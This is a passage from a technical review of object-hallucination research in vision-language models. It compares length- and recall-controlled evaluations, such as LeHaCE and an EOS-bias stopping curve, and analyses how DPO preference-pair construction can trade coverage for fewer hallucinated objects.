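If length does not cause the errors, it should be possible to remove them without shortening captions. Zheng and colleagues built HalTrapper to do this. It adds "There is also" to a finished caption and has the model continue. It then flags objects in the caption for which the model's attention over the image resembles its attention for the added object. It also flags objects the model names when asked what might lie outside the frame. During generation, it lowers the probability of the flagged objects.

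With greedy decoding, HalTrapper lowered the CHAIRs of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 52.2 to 41.6 percent. Captions stayed at about 100 words, and recall went from 80.3 to 80.1 percent. Selective EOS supervision lowered CHAIRs by a similar amount by removing 21 words per caption. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different samples of images, but HalTrapper shows that LLaVA-1.5-7B can write long captions with fewer errors than it normally makes.

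### Comparing models at one length

Whatever the cause, comparing a model that writes 20 words with one that writes 100 says little about which is more reliable. LeHaCE, the evaluation method of Wei and colleagues, compares models at the same length without cutting any captions short. It has four steps:

1. Give the model several prompts that produce captions of different lengths. For each prompt $i$, record the average length $\ell_i$ and the hallucination rate $h_i$.
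2. Fit a straight line $h(\ell)=\beta\ell+\alpha$ through these points by least squares. With $\bar{\ell}$ and $\bar{h}$ for the averages over all prompts, this gives
$$\beta=\frac{\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar{\ell})(h_i-\bar{h})}{\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar{\ell})^2}\qquad \alpha=\bar{h}-\beta\bar{\ell}$$
3. Read the hallucination rate off the line at a chosen length, which is the same for every model.
4. Report the slope $\beta$ as a second score. It measures how quickly the hallucination rate rises with each additional word.

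These are the fitted CHAIRs values on COCO for four of the 12 models, in percent. The slope is in percentage points per word.

| Model | 20 words | 40 words | 60 words | 80 words | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 5.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 37.5 | 0.53 |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 8.0 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 0.23 |
| LLaVA | 14.5 | 20.3 | 26.1 | 32.0 | 0.29 |
| Otter | 15.3 | 29.9 | 44.5 | 59.0 | 0.73 |

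InstructBLIP has the lowest rate of the 12 models at 20 words, but its line crosses LLaVA's at about 57 words, and at 80 words LLaVA's rate is lower. A ranking of the two based on one prompt would therefore depend on whether the captions were shorter or longer than about 57 words. LLaVA and Otter have almost the same rate at 20 words but are 27 points apart at 80, a difference that shows up only in the slope or at a second length.

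LeHaCE also makes results depend less on the choice of prompts. Wei and colleagues drew random sets of five prompts and compared the scores from different sets. For LLaVA, the standard deviation across sets was 20 percent of the mean for a plain average of CHAIRs and 8 percent for LeHaCE. With sets of three prompts, however, LeHaCE was much less stable than a plain average for one model, LLaMA-Adapter-v2, because three points are too few to fit a line reliably.

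A straight line is only an approximation. InstructBLIP's line gives an impossible negative hallucination rate for captions under about nine words. The slope also depends on the images. For 10 of the 12 models, it was steeper on NoCaps than on COCO, which is more similar to the models' training images. Gemini-Pro-Vision's slope rose from 0.23 on COCO to 0.60 on NoCaps, so a low slope on COCO may partly reflect a model's familiarity with COCO.

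LeHaCE doesn't measure how much of the picture a description covers, which is the bigger gap when asking whether a model makes fewer errors by saying less. One model could have a shallow slope because it recognises small objects well, and another because it fills its extra words with remarks about the mood of the scene. Both would look equally good at 80 words, although only the first would say much about the picture.

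### Errors per 100 tokens

Another way to adjust for length is to divide the number of errors by the amount of text. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, report such a rate for DAC, a method that adjusts a model's internal representations while it writes. With $h_n$ for the hallucinated object mentions in caption $n$ and $T_n$ for its number of tokens, the rate is

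$$100\cdot\frac{\sum_n h_n}{\sum_n T_n}$$

DAC reduced this rate for LLaVA-1.5 from 1.12 to 0.58. Average length fell from 99.7 to 88.9, and recall from 80.6 to 72.0 percent. Yu and colleagues conclude that shorter captions alone don't explain the improvement. They are probably right, since cutting length by 11 percent is unlikely to halve the rate. But dividing by length doesn't fully remove the effect of stopping early, because errors are more frequent towards the end. For example, if 100-token captions averaged 0.3 errors in the first half and 0.9 in the second, the rate would be 1.2. Stopping after 50 tokens would halve it to 0.6 without any change in how the model processes the image.

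The rate also does not show lost coverage. Combined with the CHAIRi scores of 13.3 and 7.3 percent, it gives roughly 7.3 correct object mentions per 100 tokens before DAC and 7.4 after it. Recall still fell by 8.6 points, probably because the captions repeated some objects more and left others out.

### Equal token budgets

A third control gives every model the same maximum number of tokens. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) used it to test a method that greatly shortens captions in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*. Attention heads are the components of a language model that determine how much each earlier part of the input contributes to the next token. They identified 32 of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B as linked to hallucination and trained only those. The training used preference pairs with a DPO-style loss, plus a penalty on object words whenever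 the heads gave little weight to the image.

On 400 COCO images, CHAIRs fell from 37.0 to 23.0 percent and CHAIRi from 15.6 to 9.6 percent. The captions also shrank from 61.1 to 29.6 words, and recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. Training the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers gave no improvement, so the choice of heads matters. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that this control doesn't show that grounding improved, because the chosen heads might have more influence over caption length.

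They then regenerated the captions with limits of 64, 80 and 128 tokens:

| Limit | Base model: words | Base model: CHAIRs | Trained model: words | Trained model: CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 49.5 | 28.0% | 27.9 | 21.5% |
| 80 tokens | 60.8 | 36.5% | 29.6 | 23.0% |
| 128 tokens | 84.2 | 51.3% | 43.7 | 21.5% |

When captions are limited to 64 tokens, the trained model still produces 23 percent fewer faulty captions than the base model, so the gain can't come entirely from errors that the base model makes after its 64th token. Shorter captions could still be the cause, because a shared limit only sets a maximum length. Even under the tightest limit, the trained model writes 44 percent fewer words. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't match the lengths, but they go too far in saying that the test rules out generating less as the cause of the entire reduction.

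The relative reduction grows to 58 percent at 128 tokens, which they interpret as the base model drifting away from the image while the trained one does not. But the base model's descriptions also grow by 35 words between the smallest and largest limits, and the trained model's by only 16. It is fairer to compare the trained model at 128 tokens, where it writes 43.7 words, with the base model at 64 tokens, where it writes 49.5. The gap in CHAIRs is then 6.5 points. Between the 64- and 80-token limits, the base model's CHAIRs rises by about 0.75 points per word. If that trend held down to 43.7 words, the base model would score about 24 percent, against 21.5 for the trained model. That gap of two or three points is well within the uncertainty of a 400-image sample.

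This extrapolation is rough, and the trained model's figures are also odd. If decoding was greedy, raising the limit can only add text to a caption, so a caption with an error at 80 tokens must still have it at 128. But the trained model's CHAIRs falls from 23.0 to 21.5 percent, which suggests that the runs differed in more than the limit. The budget comparison also doesn't report recall at each limit, so it can't show how many real objects each model named. Answering that requires matching captions by coverage instead of length.

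## How preference pairs can reward leaving things out

The DPO loss responds to every difference between the two captions in a pair, including how much detail they give. If the more accurate caption tends to be the sparser one, a model can lower the loss by writing sparser captions.

Yu and colleagues, who built RLHF-V, divide the difference between two responses into the behaviour people want, shallow regularities that happen to accompany it in the data, and random variation in wording. A model that learns the shallow regularities can fit the training pairs without getting better at the task. One regularity they give as an example is that preferred responses use certain words more often. Caption length and the number of objects named could work in the same way.

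### The loss, token by token

Written out over the tokens of a response, the quantity $s(y)$ in the DPO loss becomes a sum:

$$s(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens, normally including the EOS token. Training follows the gradient of the loss, which Zhao and colleagues write out in their paper on HA-DPO. For a single pair it is

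$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,w\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],\qquad w=\sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_l)-s(y_w))\big)$$

The weight $w$ is one number for the whole pair. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. Each token of the rejected caption gets the same weight, so training lowers the log-probability of tokens that name a real dog as well as those that name an invented bench.

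The effect on individual tokens is less uniform. Where the two captions open with the same words, the upward and downward pushes on those words cancel exactly. The effect also depends on the model's confidence. If a token has probability $p$, raising its score slightly changes its log-probability at a rate of $1-p$. This rate is 0.05 for a "dog" with probability 0.95, 0.5 for a barely visible traffic light with probability 0.5, and 0.6 for an invented bench with probability 0.4. Training therefore affects obvious objects little, but it affects a real object that the model is unsure about almost as much as an invented one.

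A caption's length affects $s$ because $s$ is a sum over tokens. Suppose the base model gives the EOS token a probability of 0.2 at the end of every sentence, and training raises this to 0.3 regardless of the image. Each caption gains $\log(0.3/0.2)$, or 0.41, where it stops, and loses $\log(0.8/0.7)$, or 0.13, at each earlier sentence end. As a result, $s$ rises from 0 to 0.27 for a preferred caption of two sentences and falls to −0.13 for a rejected caption of five. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.65, although the model has learned nothing about the image.

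If the preferred caption were the longer one, making the model stop earlier would raise the loss. Training therefore rewards stopping early only if preferred captions tend to be shorter than rejected ones across the training set, which depends on how the developers choose the pairs.

### How CHAIR-DPO picks a winner

CHAIR-DPO has the most explicit selection rule of the methods discussed here. Compagnoni and colleagues build each pair in four steps:

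1. They take an image and a prompt from LLaVA's instruction data, discard the reference answer, and sample two new answers from the model they want to train.
2. They run an object detector called DETR on the image to list the COCO objects in it.
3. They compute the CHAIRi of each answer, counting any named COCO object that is not on the detector's list as wrong.
4. They prefer the answer with the lower CHAIRi and discard the pair if the two scores are equal.

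Discarding ties removes nearly 90 percent of the data and leaves about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Now imagine a street photograph that contains eight COCO objects but no bench, and two sampled captions:

- Caption A: "A woman walks a dog past a bicycle."
- Caption B: "A woman with a backpack walks a dog past a bicycle and a bench, while a car waits at a traffic light."

| | Right | Wrong | CHAIRi | Recall | F1 |
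|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption A | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Caption B | 6 | 1 | 14% | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Caption A wins, although caption B names twice as many real objects and has a much better F1. Training then lowers the probability of caption B as a whole. Both captions name the woman, the dog and the bicycle, so the effects on those words at least partly cancel out. The backpack, the car and the traffic light appear only in caption B, so training on this pair lowers their probability along with that of the bench.

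If caption B had left out the bench, both captions would have a CHAIRi of zero, and the rule would discard the pair. The rule therefore never trains the model to prefer the fuller of two error-free captions. When both captions contain an error, mentioning more real objects helps, because one wrong object out of eight gives a lower CHAIRi than one out of three. Repeating a real object also helps, because the rule counts every mention.

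To see which tendency is stronger, suppose one caption names three objects and another names eight, each object once, and each object has a 0.1 probability of being wrong, independently of the others. The short caption wins 42 percent of such pairs, the long one wins 26 percent, and the rest are ties. Without the ties, the short caption wins 62 percent of pairs, although both captions are equally reliable about each object. Real errors cluster, which changes these numbers, and objects mentioned late are less reliable, which would tilt the numbers further towards short captions.

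Other parts of the procedure may add to the effect. If the detector misses a small traffic light, a caption that correctly names it is counted as having an error. Compagnoni and colleagues also choose the final model by its CHAIRi on 500 held-out examples, without considering coverage. They describe no step that matches the two answers in length or number of real objects.

One of the paper's examples shows how this might happen. Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B described a red sports car on a tree-lined road, with a stop sign in the distance, some other cars and a person. The paper marks the other cars and the person as hallucinations but not the stop sign, yet after training the model leaves out all three.

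Compagnoni and colleagues also trained models without discarding ties, choosing the winner of each tied pair at random. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with $\beta$ at 0.2, discarding the ties lowered AMBER's CHAIR from 3.4 to 3.0 percent, but also lowered Cover from 48.4 to 46.6 percent. Both scores fell in all six comparisons (three values of $\beta$ for each of two base models). We would expect this if the remaining pairs favour sparser captions, because random labels have no such bias. But removing random labels also makes the training signal cleaner, so the model may have learned all the preferences in the pairs more strongly.

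### Pairs that share most of their text

Another way to build a pair is to edit one response to make the other. If the edit changes only the errors, both responses should mention nearly the same real objects.

RLHF-V comes closest to keeping the level of detail equal within a pair, because its annotators corrected an average of 2.65 segments per response and left the rest alone. Only 41 percent of the corrections concerned objects. Most of the others changed a position, number, attribute or action, which usually leaves the object in the text. The corrected responses averaged 64.4 words, but Yu and colleagues don't report the length before correction or how much of the image either response covers.

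They also changed the loss so that corrected segments count for more. In place of the plain sum, they use

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\in u}\log p_i+\gamma\sum_{i\in c}\log p_i\Big],\qquad N=|u|+\gamma|c|$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the input and the text before it, $u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $c$ is the set of corrected ones, and $\gamma$ is 5. In an 80-token response with 10 corrected tokens, those 10 carry 42 percent of the weight instead of 12.5 percent. Dividing by $N$ prevents longer responses from getting higher scores just because of their length. It would not remove the reward for stopping early if the lengths were very unequal. In the EOS example above, the average would still be positive for the short caption and negative for the long one.

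The new weighted loss made only a small difference. On 146 prompts, the base model, Muffin, hallucinated in 74.7 percent of its responses. Fine-tuning on ordinary visual questions reduced this to 65.1 percent, and adding the preference pairs with plain DPO reduced it to 57.5 percent. With the weighted loss, the rate was 55.5 percent, or about three fewer responses than with plain DPO.

POVID works in the opposite direction, by having GPT-4V insert errors into an existing training answer. Zhou and colleagues prompt it for a caption that is "generally similar" to the original, with the same main meaning, but they don't specify a length. In their example, the original describes two men in a boat with a television, and the altered version adds fishing poles. The added objects make the rejected caption longer (107 words, against 89 for the preferred one), but the preferred caption leaves out hardly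 anything true that the rejected one contains.

A second stage of POVID produces rejected responses with exactly as many tokens as the preferred ones. For each position, the model receives a noisy version of the image and the preferred response up to that point, and its most probable next token becomes the rejected token. Most of the rejected tokens are probably identical to the preferred ones.

The preferred and rejected responses in HA-DPO are less balanced in content than its design suggests. The errors in the rejected responses are the model's own, although Lee describes them as inserted. GPT-4 corrects these errors and rewrites both responses several times in one style, and each step can change how much a response contains.

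In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the model describes a group of skiers. GPT-4 marks the trees, blue sky and clouds as hallucinations because no annotation mentions them, although they may well have been in the photograph. The corrected version drops them, adds a smiling woman and the number of skiers, and has 67 words, compared with 82 in the original. The gap grows when GPT-4 rewrites both versions. The first rejected rewrite has 83 words and the first preferred one has 38, because GPT-4 merged several repetitive sentences about ski equipment. The other rewrites differ in length by a similar amount. This is one image out of 2,000, and Zhao and colleagues report no average lengths or object counts, so the imbalance may be smaller for other images.

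Zhao and colleagues had a good reason to equalise style. Before the rewriting step, the rejected text was the model's own, while the preferred text was partly GPT-4's. Training MiniGPT-4 on such pairs made it repeat words and sentences. They measured this by the share of four-word sequences in a description that were distinct, which was 98.0 percent before training. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the share after training was 25.9 percent without the rewriting step and 90.0 percent with it. Raising $\beta$ to 1.0 nearly closed the gap, with 91.8 percent without the step and 95.4 percent with it. This is fairly direct evidence that an incidental difference between the preferred and rejected texts can affect what a model learns from DPO. However, it concerns style and doesn't show how strong the effect of a difference in length or coverage would be.

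### Counting claims or averaging them

With AI feedback, as in RLAIF-V, a model rather than an object detector judges the captions. If the model checks each claim in a caption separately, a rule has to combine the verdicts into a single preference, and that rule can favour sparse captions even if every verdict is correct.

In the street example, caption A wins if the rule counts wrong claims (0 against 1) or takes the share of claims that are right (100 against 86 percent). Caption B wins if the rule subtracts wrong claims from right ones (5 against 3), because that rule rewards coverage.

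Scoring captions by their number of errors penalizes long captions more than scoring them by the share of claims that are correct. A caption with 12 correct claims and 2 wrong ones has more errors than a caption with 2 correct and 1 wrong, but a higher share of its claims are correct (86 percent versus 67 percent). Scoring by share, as CHAIRi does, still gives a perfect score to a caption that makes only one safe claim.

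### What the trained models show

If the pairs cause the loss of detail, models trained on edited pairs should keep more detail than models trained on pairs of separately written responses. Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on four sets of pairs, which gives a rough test of this. VLFeedback and LLaVA-RLHF use separate responses, while RLHF-V and POVID use edited ones. The last column is a GPT-4 score for detailed descriptions, where higher is better.

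| Pairs | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Detail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 66.8% | 12.7% | 53.4 |
| VLFeedback | 56.3% | 11.4% | 49.3 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 54.0% | 9.3% | 43.3 |
| RLHF-V | 44.6% | 7.9% | 56.1 |
| POVID | 31.8% | 5.4% | 60.1 |

All four sets reduced hallucination, but the detail score fell with separate responses and rose with edited ones, as the account predicts. This is weak evidence, because the detail score comes from a benchmark with only 24 images and does not measure recall. The four sets also differ in their images, prompts and source of text.

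The POVID result has a further problem, which is that Lee found almost no improvement when he tested the released model in 2026. On his 500 COCO images, CHAIRi fell by only 0.72 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.70 to 2.04, and several other scores got worse:

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | POVID |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIRi (COCO) | 14.39% | 13.67% |
| CHAIRs (COCO) | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| Recall (COCO) | 80.5% | 81.4% |
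| Words per caption (COCO) | 89.7 | 96.9 |
| CHAIR (AMBER) | 7.50% | 9.80% |
| Cover (AMBER) | 51.8% | 52.4% |

Compagnoni and colleagues also report little change for POVID on AMBER, where its CHAIR is 7.4 percent against 7.6 percent for the base model and its Cover is 51.3 percent against 51.7 percent. Nobody has explained the gap between these results and the original ones. The evaluations probably differ in more than their images, since even the base model's CHAIRs is almost 20 points higher in the original paper than in Lee's tests.

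POVID's stable recall fits the idea that pairs with nearly equal content don't teach a model to leave things out. But POVID hardly reduced hallucination in Lee's tests, so its results can't show that balanced pairs reduce hallucination while preserving coverage. GPT-4V's inserted errors may be ones that LLaVA would rarely make, so making them less likely would change little. POVID's preferred responses also include long captions from LLaVA's own training data, the kind that Yue and colleagues blame for late stopping. This could explain why its captions grew longer and more of them contained an error.

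HA-DPO's published example is far more unbalanced than POVID's, yet HA-DPO lost only about 4 points of recall in Lee's tests, while CHAIR-DPO lost about 15. If that example is typical, imbalance within pairs can't be the only thing that affects recall.

The methods also differ in how they train. POVID used a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ and updated the model after every example, while CHAIR-DPO used a peak rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ and batches of 64. CHAIR-DPO trains on pairs of responses sampled from the model itself, while POVID's main stage uses no such responses. The few released models differ in too many ways to tell which difference caused the loss of coverage. Lee makes no causal claim about training, and suggests that future work test pairs with similar recall.

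CHAIR-DPO would be convenient for running that test. Researchers could sample more captions per image and build two sets of pairs, one in which both captions in a pair name the same number of real objects and one without that restriction. They could then train a model on each set, using the same number of pairs and identical settings. If the pairs are the main reason coverage falls, it should fall much less with the matched set.

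## How much of the gain early stopping reproduces

The effect of lower coverage on hallucination can be measured without retraining. If the base model stops early enough to name as few real objects as a preference-trained model does, its hallucination rate falls too. Lee compared this drop with the improvement in four trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. On COCO images, early stopping reproduces between 58 and 86 percent of the improvement for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR.

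These are the raw results on 500 COCO images and on AMBER. The hallucination and coverage scores are percentages, and the object and word counts are averages per COCO caption.

| Model | CHAIRi (COCO) | Recall (COCO) | Object categories | Words | CHAIR (AMBER) | Cover (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.39 | 80.5 | 3.2 | 89.7 | 7.50 | 51.8 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.39 | 68.4 | 2.2 | 93.4 | 3.04 | 50.0 |
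| CHAIR-DPO | 3.90 | 65.1 | 2.1 | 77.6 | 3.12 | 46.6 |
| CSR | 5.49 | 66.0 | 2.2 | 75.1 | 4.41 | 45.1 |
| HA-DPO | 12.07 | 76.2 | 2.8 | 83.5 | 6.61 | 49.8 |

All four trained models make fewer errors but also cover fewer objects on both benchmarks, and none has a significantly better set-level F1 on COCO. On AMBER, a similar metric stays about the same for RLAIF-V and drops for the other three.

F1 weighs invented objects against missing ones. Comparing models at the same recall avoids this, because when two models find the same share of the real objects, the one that invents fewer is better under any weighting.

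### Making the base model stop earlier

Lee lowers the base model's recall by adding a constant, the EOS bias, to the score of the EOS token at every step. A positive bias makes the model end its captions sooner. Its weights stay the same, so any drop in its hallucination rate comes only from stopping sooner. Each value of the bias gives one recall and one hallucination rate, and these points form the stopping curve.

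Under greedy decoding, a single set of ordinary captions is enough to compute the whole curve. Let $\ell_t(v)$ be the log-probability of token $v$ at step $t$ of the ordinary caption, and let $m_t$ be the highest log-probability of any token other than the EOS token at that step. With a bias $b\ge 0$, the model stops at the first step where

$$\ell_t(\text{EOS})+b\ \ge\ m_t$$

Before that step, the bias is too small to change which token scores highest. The model therefore writes the same words as it would without the bias, so the scores at the next step are also the same. The biased caption is the ordinary caption, cut at the first step that meets the condition.

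Suppose a caption has five sentences, and the EOS token trails the best alternative by 6 after the first, 3 after the second, 4 after the third, 1.5 after the fourth, and more than 6 everywhere else before the end. A bias of 2 then ends the caption after the fourth sentence, a bias from 3 up to just under 6 ends it after the second, and a bias of 6 ends it after the first. Lee compared captions cut this way with directly generated ones for 16 images at five biases, and they matched every time. This shortcut doesn't work with sampling, where each bias would need its own runs.

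Lee next finds the bias at which the base model has the same recall as the trained model. A bias chosen on the same images used for the comparison would partly fit chance features of those images, so he splits the images at random into two halves, chooses the bias on one half and compares the models on the other. He then swaps the halves, does this for five random splits, and adds up the object counts from all ten comparisons. On COCO, the recall of the stopped base model was within 0.55 points of the trained model's. To estimate the uncertainty, he redraws the images 1,000 times with replacement and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

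Three quantities summarise the comparison. Let $H_0$ be the base model's hallucination rate, $H$ and $R$ the trained model's hallucination rate and recall, and $S_0(R)$ the height of the stopping curve at recall $R$. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{raw}}=H_0-H\qquad \Delta_S=S_0(R)-H\qquad s=1-\frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_{\text{raw}}}=\frac{H_0-S_0(R)}{H_0-H}$$

The raw gain $\Delta_{\text{raw}}$ is the improvement that papers normally report. The stopping-controlled gain $\Delta_S$ is the part of it that remains at equal recall. The stopping share $s$ is the fraction of the raw gain that the base model achieves by stopping earlier.

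On COCO, CHAIRi is 14.39 percent for the base model and 3.39 percent for RLAIF-V, a raw gain of 11.00 points. Stopping the base model early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall lowers its CHAIRi to 7.65 percent, which reproduces 6.74 points, or 61 percent, of that gain. The remaining 4.26 points are the stopping-controlled gain.

### What remains at equal recall

Lee repeated the comparison on a second, held-out set of 500 COCO images and on AMBER. The gains below are in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

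| Model | Images | Raw gain | Stopping-controlled gain | Stopping share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | COCO | 11.00 | 4.26 (2.62 to 6.08) | 61% (48 to 74) |
| | COCO, held-out | 11.86 | 4.99 (3.53 to 6.43) | 58% |
| | AMBER | 4.46 | 3.58 (2.57 to 4.57) | 20% (6 to 37) |
| CHAIR-DPO | COCO | 10.49 | 2.39 (0.97 to 4.13) | 77% (63 to 90) |
| | COCO, held-out | 11.84 | 4.61 (3.10 to 6.11) | 61% |
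| | AMBER | 4.39 | 1.56 (0.92 to 2.30) | 64% (50 to 77) |
| CSR | COCO | 8.90 | 1.28 (−0.03 to 2.75) | 86% (72 to 100) |
| | COCO, held-out | 9.62 | 2.46 (1.10 to 3.58) | 74% |
| | AMBER | 3.09 | −0.10 (−0.70 to 0.55) | 103% (84 to 127) |
| HA-DPO | COCO | 2.32 | −1.49 (−4.40 to 1.30) | 164% (−432 to 897) |
| | COCO, held-out | 4.18 | 1.09 (−0.39 to 3.06) | 74% |
| | AMBER | 0.89 | −0.14 (−1.04 to 0.68) | 115% (45 to 469) |

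RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO keep a clear advantage on all three sets of images. CSR keeps a smaller advantage on the held-out COCO images and none on AMBER. CSR's result on the first COCO set is borderline, since generating the base model's captions in batches of 16 instead of 32 moved the lower end of the interval from −0.03 to 0.16.

HA-DPO has no measurable advantage at equal recall. Its share of 164 percent on COCO means that stopping the base model early improved it more than HA-DPO training did, but the interval is too wide for the number to be useful. The share is unstable because it is divided by a small raw gain, so the stopping-controlled gain is the better figure for HA-DPO.

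The share of RLAIF-V's gain that early stopping reproduces falls from about 60 percent on COCO to 20 percent on AMBER because RLAIF-V loses much less coverage on AMBER. Its Cover there is only 1.8 points below the base model's, so the base model needs to stop only slightly earlier to match it, while the recall gap on COCO is 12 points. Lee doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that AMBER's longer object list includes floors and other background objects that RLAIF-V still mentions. The share depends on the benchmark as well as the model, and quoting only the COCO figure would make RLAIF-V look worse than it is.

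Compagnoni and colleagues left open how much of CHAIR-DPO's drop in errors the drop in coverage alone would have produced, and the AMBER result helps answer this. The model Lee tested has almost the same AMBER scores as their model with $\beta$ at 0.2, and by his measure early stopping would have produced about 64 percent of the improvement.

Models with similar raw gains can also differ at equal recall. On the first COCO set, RLAIF-V's raw gain exceeds CHAIR-DPO's by 0.51 points (−0.58 to 1.60). At equal recall, its lead is 1.87 points (0.27 to 3.36) on that set and 2.02 points (0.99 to 2.92) on AMBER. But the lead shrinks to about 0.4 points on the held-out COCO images, so the lead on COCO may be partly due to chance.

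### Why matching length gives a different answer

Lee also used the EOS bias to match word count instead of recall. Early stopping then reproduces only 14 percent of the gain on COCO for CHAIR-DPO, 22 percent for CSR and 24 percent for HA-DPO. It reproduces none for RLAIF-V, whose captions are longer than the base model's, so there is nothing to cut. On AMBER, it reproduces 0 to 19 percent.

The two controls give different results because the trained models' captions include fewer objects but aren't much shorter. The base model's captions include 3.6 different object categories per 100 words, and RLAIF-V's include 2.4. Shortening the base model's captions from 90 words to CHAIR-DPO's 78 removes only about the last sentence. The shortened captions still include more objects and more errors than CHAIR-DPO's.

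Matching the average length could hide differences between individual images, so Lee also cut each base caption to the number of words in the trained model's caption of the same image. This reproduced 6 percent of the gain for RLAIF-V, 19 percent for CHAIR-DPO and 28 percent for CSR. Cutting each caption to the same number of object mentions instead reproduced 52, 52 and 57 percent, so the number of object mentions matters far more here than the number of words.

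Among captions of equal length, preference training accounts for nearly all of the improvement. However, the trained model's captions name fewer of the real objects, which the length-matched scores don't show.

Lee did not test LeHaCE, Wei and colleagues' length-based method, so his length-matching figures apply only to captions shortened with the EOS bias. Still, any method that controls only for length can miss a loss of coverage in captions that stay long.

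The same problem affects a check in *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026), which tests CAS, a method that steers the model during generation. The paper cuts the captions with and without CAS to their first 64 tokens and finds that CHAIRs is still substantially lower with CAS for all four base models. The gain therefore can't come only from avoiding errors late in the caption. F1 is also no lower with CAS, which is reassuring, but F1 can stay level while recall drops, as happens with RLAIF-V.

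Another option is to set a minimum recall. *Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) compares only settings that keep at least 95 percent of the base model's recall. Within that limit, its method RUDDER lowers CHAIRs by 33 percent and CHAIRi by 29 percent on average across three models.

Lee's curve suggests that early stopping alone can reduce hallucination substantially within this limit. When LLaVA-1.5-7B stops early enough to match HA-DPO, it keeps 95 percent of its recall, while its CHAIRs falls by 27 percent and its CHAIRi by 26 percent. RUDDER may have lost less recall than the limit allows, and its models and images differ from Lee's. But a reduction of about 30 percent at 95 percent of the original recall isn't much better than early stopping achieves on Lee's images.

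### Equal recall leaves other differences

Two sets of captions can have the same recall and still be quite different. This table compares each trained model with the base model stopped at about the same recall on COCO. Word and object-mention counts are averages per caption.

| Captions from | Words | Object mentions | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 93.4 | 5.5 | 14.8% | 3.4% |
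| Base model, stopped to match RLAIF-V | 51.8 | 4.6 | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77.6 | 5.9 | 14.0% | 3.9% |
| Base model, stopped to match CHAIR-DPO | 47.6 | 4.2 | 18.6% | 6.3% |
| CSR | 75.1 | 6.2 | 21.0% | 5.5% |
| Base model, stopped to match CSR | 49.2 | 4.3 | 20.0% | 6.8% |
| HA-DPO | 83.5 | 7.2 | 38.6% | 12.1% |
| Base model, stopped to match HA-DPO | 66.5 | 5.8 | 34.6% | 10.6% |

The trained models' captions are 1.3 to 1.8 times as long and mention objects more often, but they cover no more of the real objects. Many of the extra mentions must therefore be repeats, and repeating a real object lowers CHAIRi.

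For CSR, repetition may account for the whole remaining gain on this set. Multiplying mentions per caption by the error rate gives about 0.34 false mentions per caption for CSR and 0.29 for the stopped base model. Slightly more of CSR's captions also contain an error. Its CHAIRi is still lower because the metric divides errors by total mentions, and CSR makes more mentions. RLAIF-V makes only about half as many false mentions as the stopped base model (0.19 against 0.35), so repetition does not explain its advantage.

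Counting each object once supports a similar conclusion. On the held-out images, the stopped base model has a distinct-object hallucination rate of 17.5 percent at a recall of 72.3 percent and 16.4 percent at a recall of 70.4 percent. If the rate kept falling with recall at that pace, it would be about 14 percent at RLAIF-V's recall and 13 percent at the recall of CHAIR-DPO and CSR. The actual rates are 8.4 percent for RLAIF-V, 7.6 percent for CHAIR-DPO and 12.2 percent for CSR. This extrapolation is rough, but it suggests that RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO have a substantial advantage over early stopping and CSR has very little.

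### Reproducing a gain and causing it

The 61 percent is the share of RLAIF-V's improvement that early stopping, a very simple method, could have achieved for the same loss of coverage. Lee calls it a reproduction ratio and makes no causal claim about training. It doesn't measure how much of the improvement early stopping caused, because RLAIF-V doesn't stop early. RLAIF-V writes 93 words where the stopped base model writes 52, and when Lee made it write even more, hardly any of the missing objects came back.

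The share also depends on which simple method we choose. Asking the base model to describe the image "briefly" instead of "in detail" gives captions of 74 words on COCO, with a recall of 79.0 percent and a CHAIRi of 11.5 percent. At the same recall, the stopping curve has a CHAIRi of 13.2 percent. This difference of 1.69 points is uncertain (−0.63 to 3.48), but on AMBER the difference is smaller and clearer, at 0.83 points (0.09 to 1.72). Changing the prompt can therefore reduce hallucination more than the EOS bias does, at least when little coverage is lost.

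This could mean that the base model can reproduce more of the gain than the stopping share suggests. To check, Lee used whichever of the EOS bias, the brief prompt and keeping only the first few sentences gave the best result. On COCO, the shares hardly changed, at 59 percent for RLAIF-V, 77 percent for CHAIR-DPO and 90 percent for CSR. RLAIF-V's share is slightly lower than before because he did not use separate halves of the images for this check. On AMBER, its share rose from 20 to 31 percent. The brief prompt alone can't lower recall to the trained models' level, and an obvious next step would be to combine it with an EOS bias.

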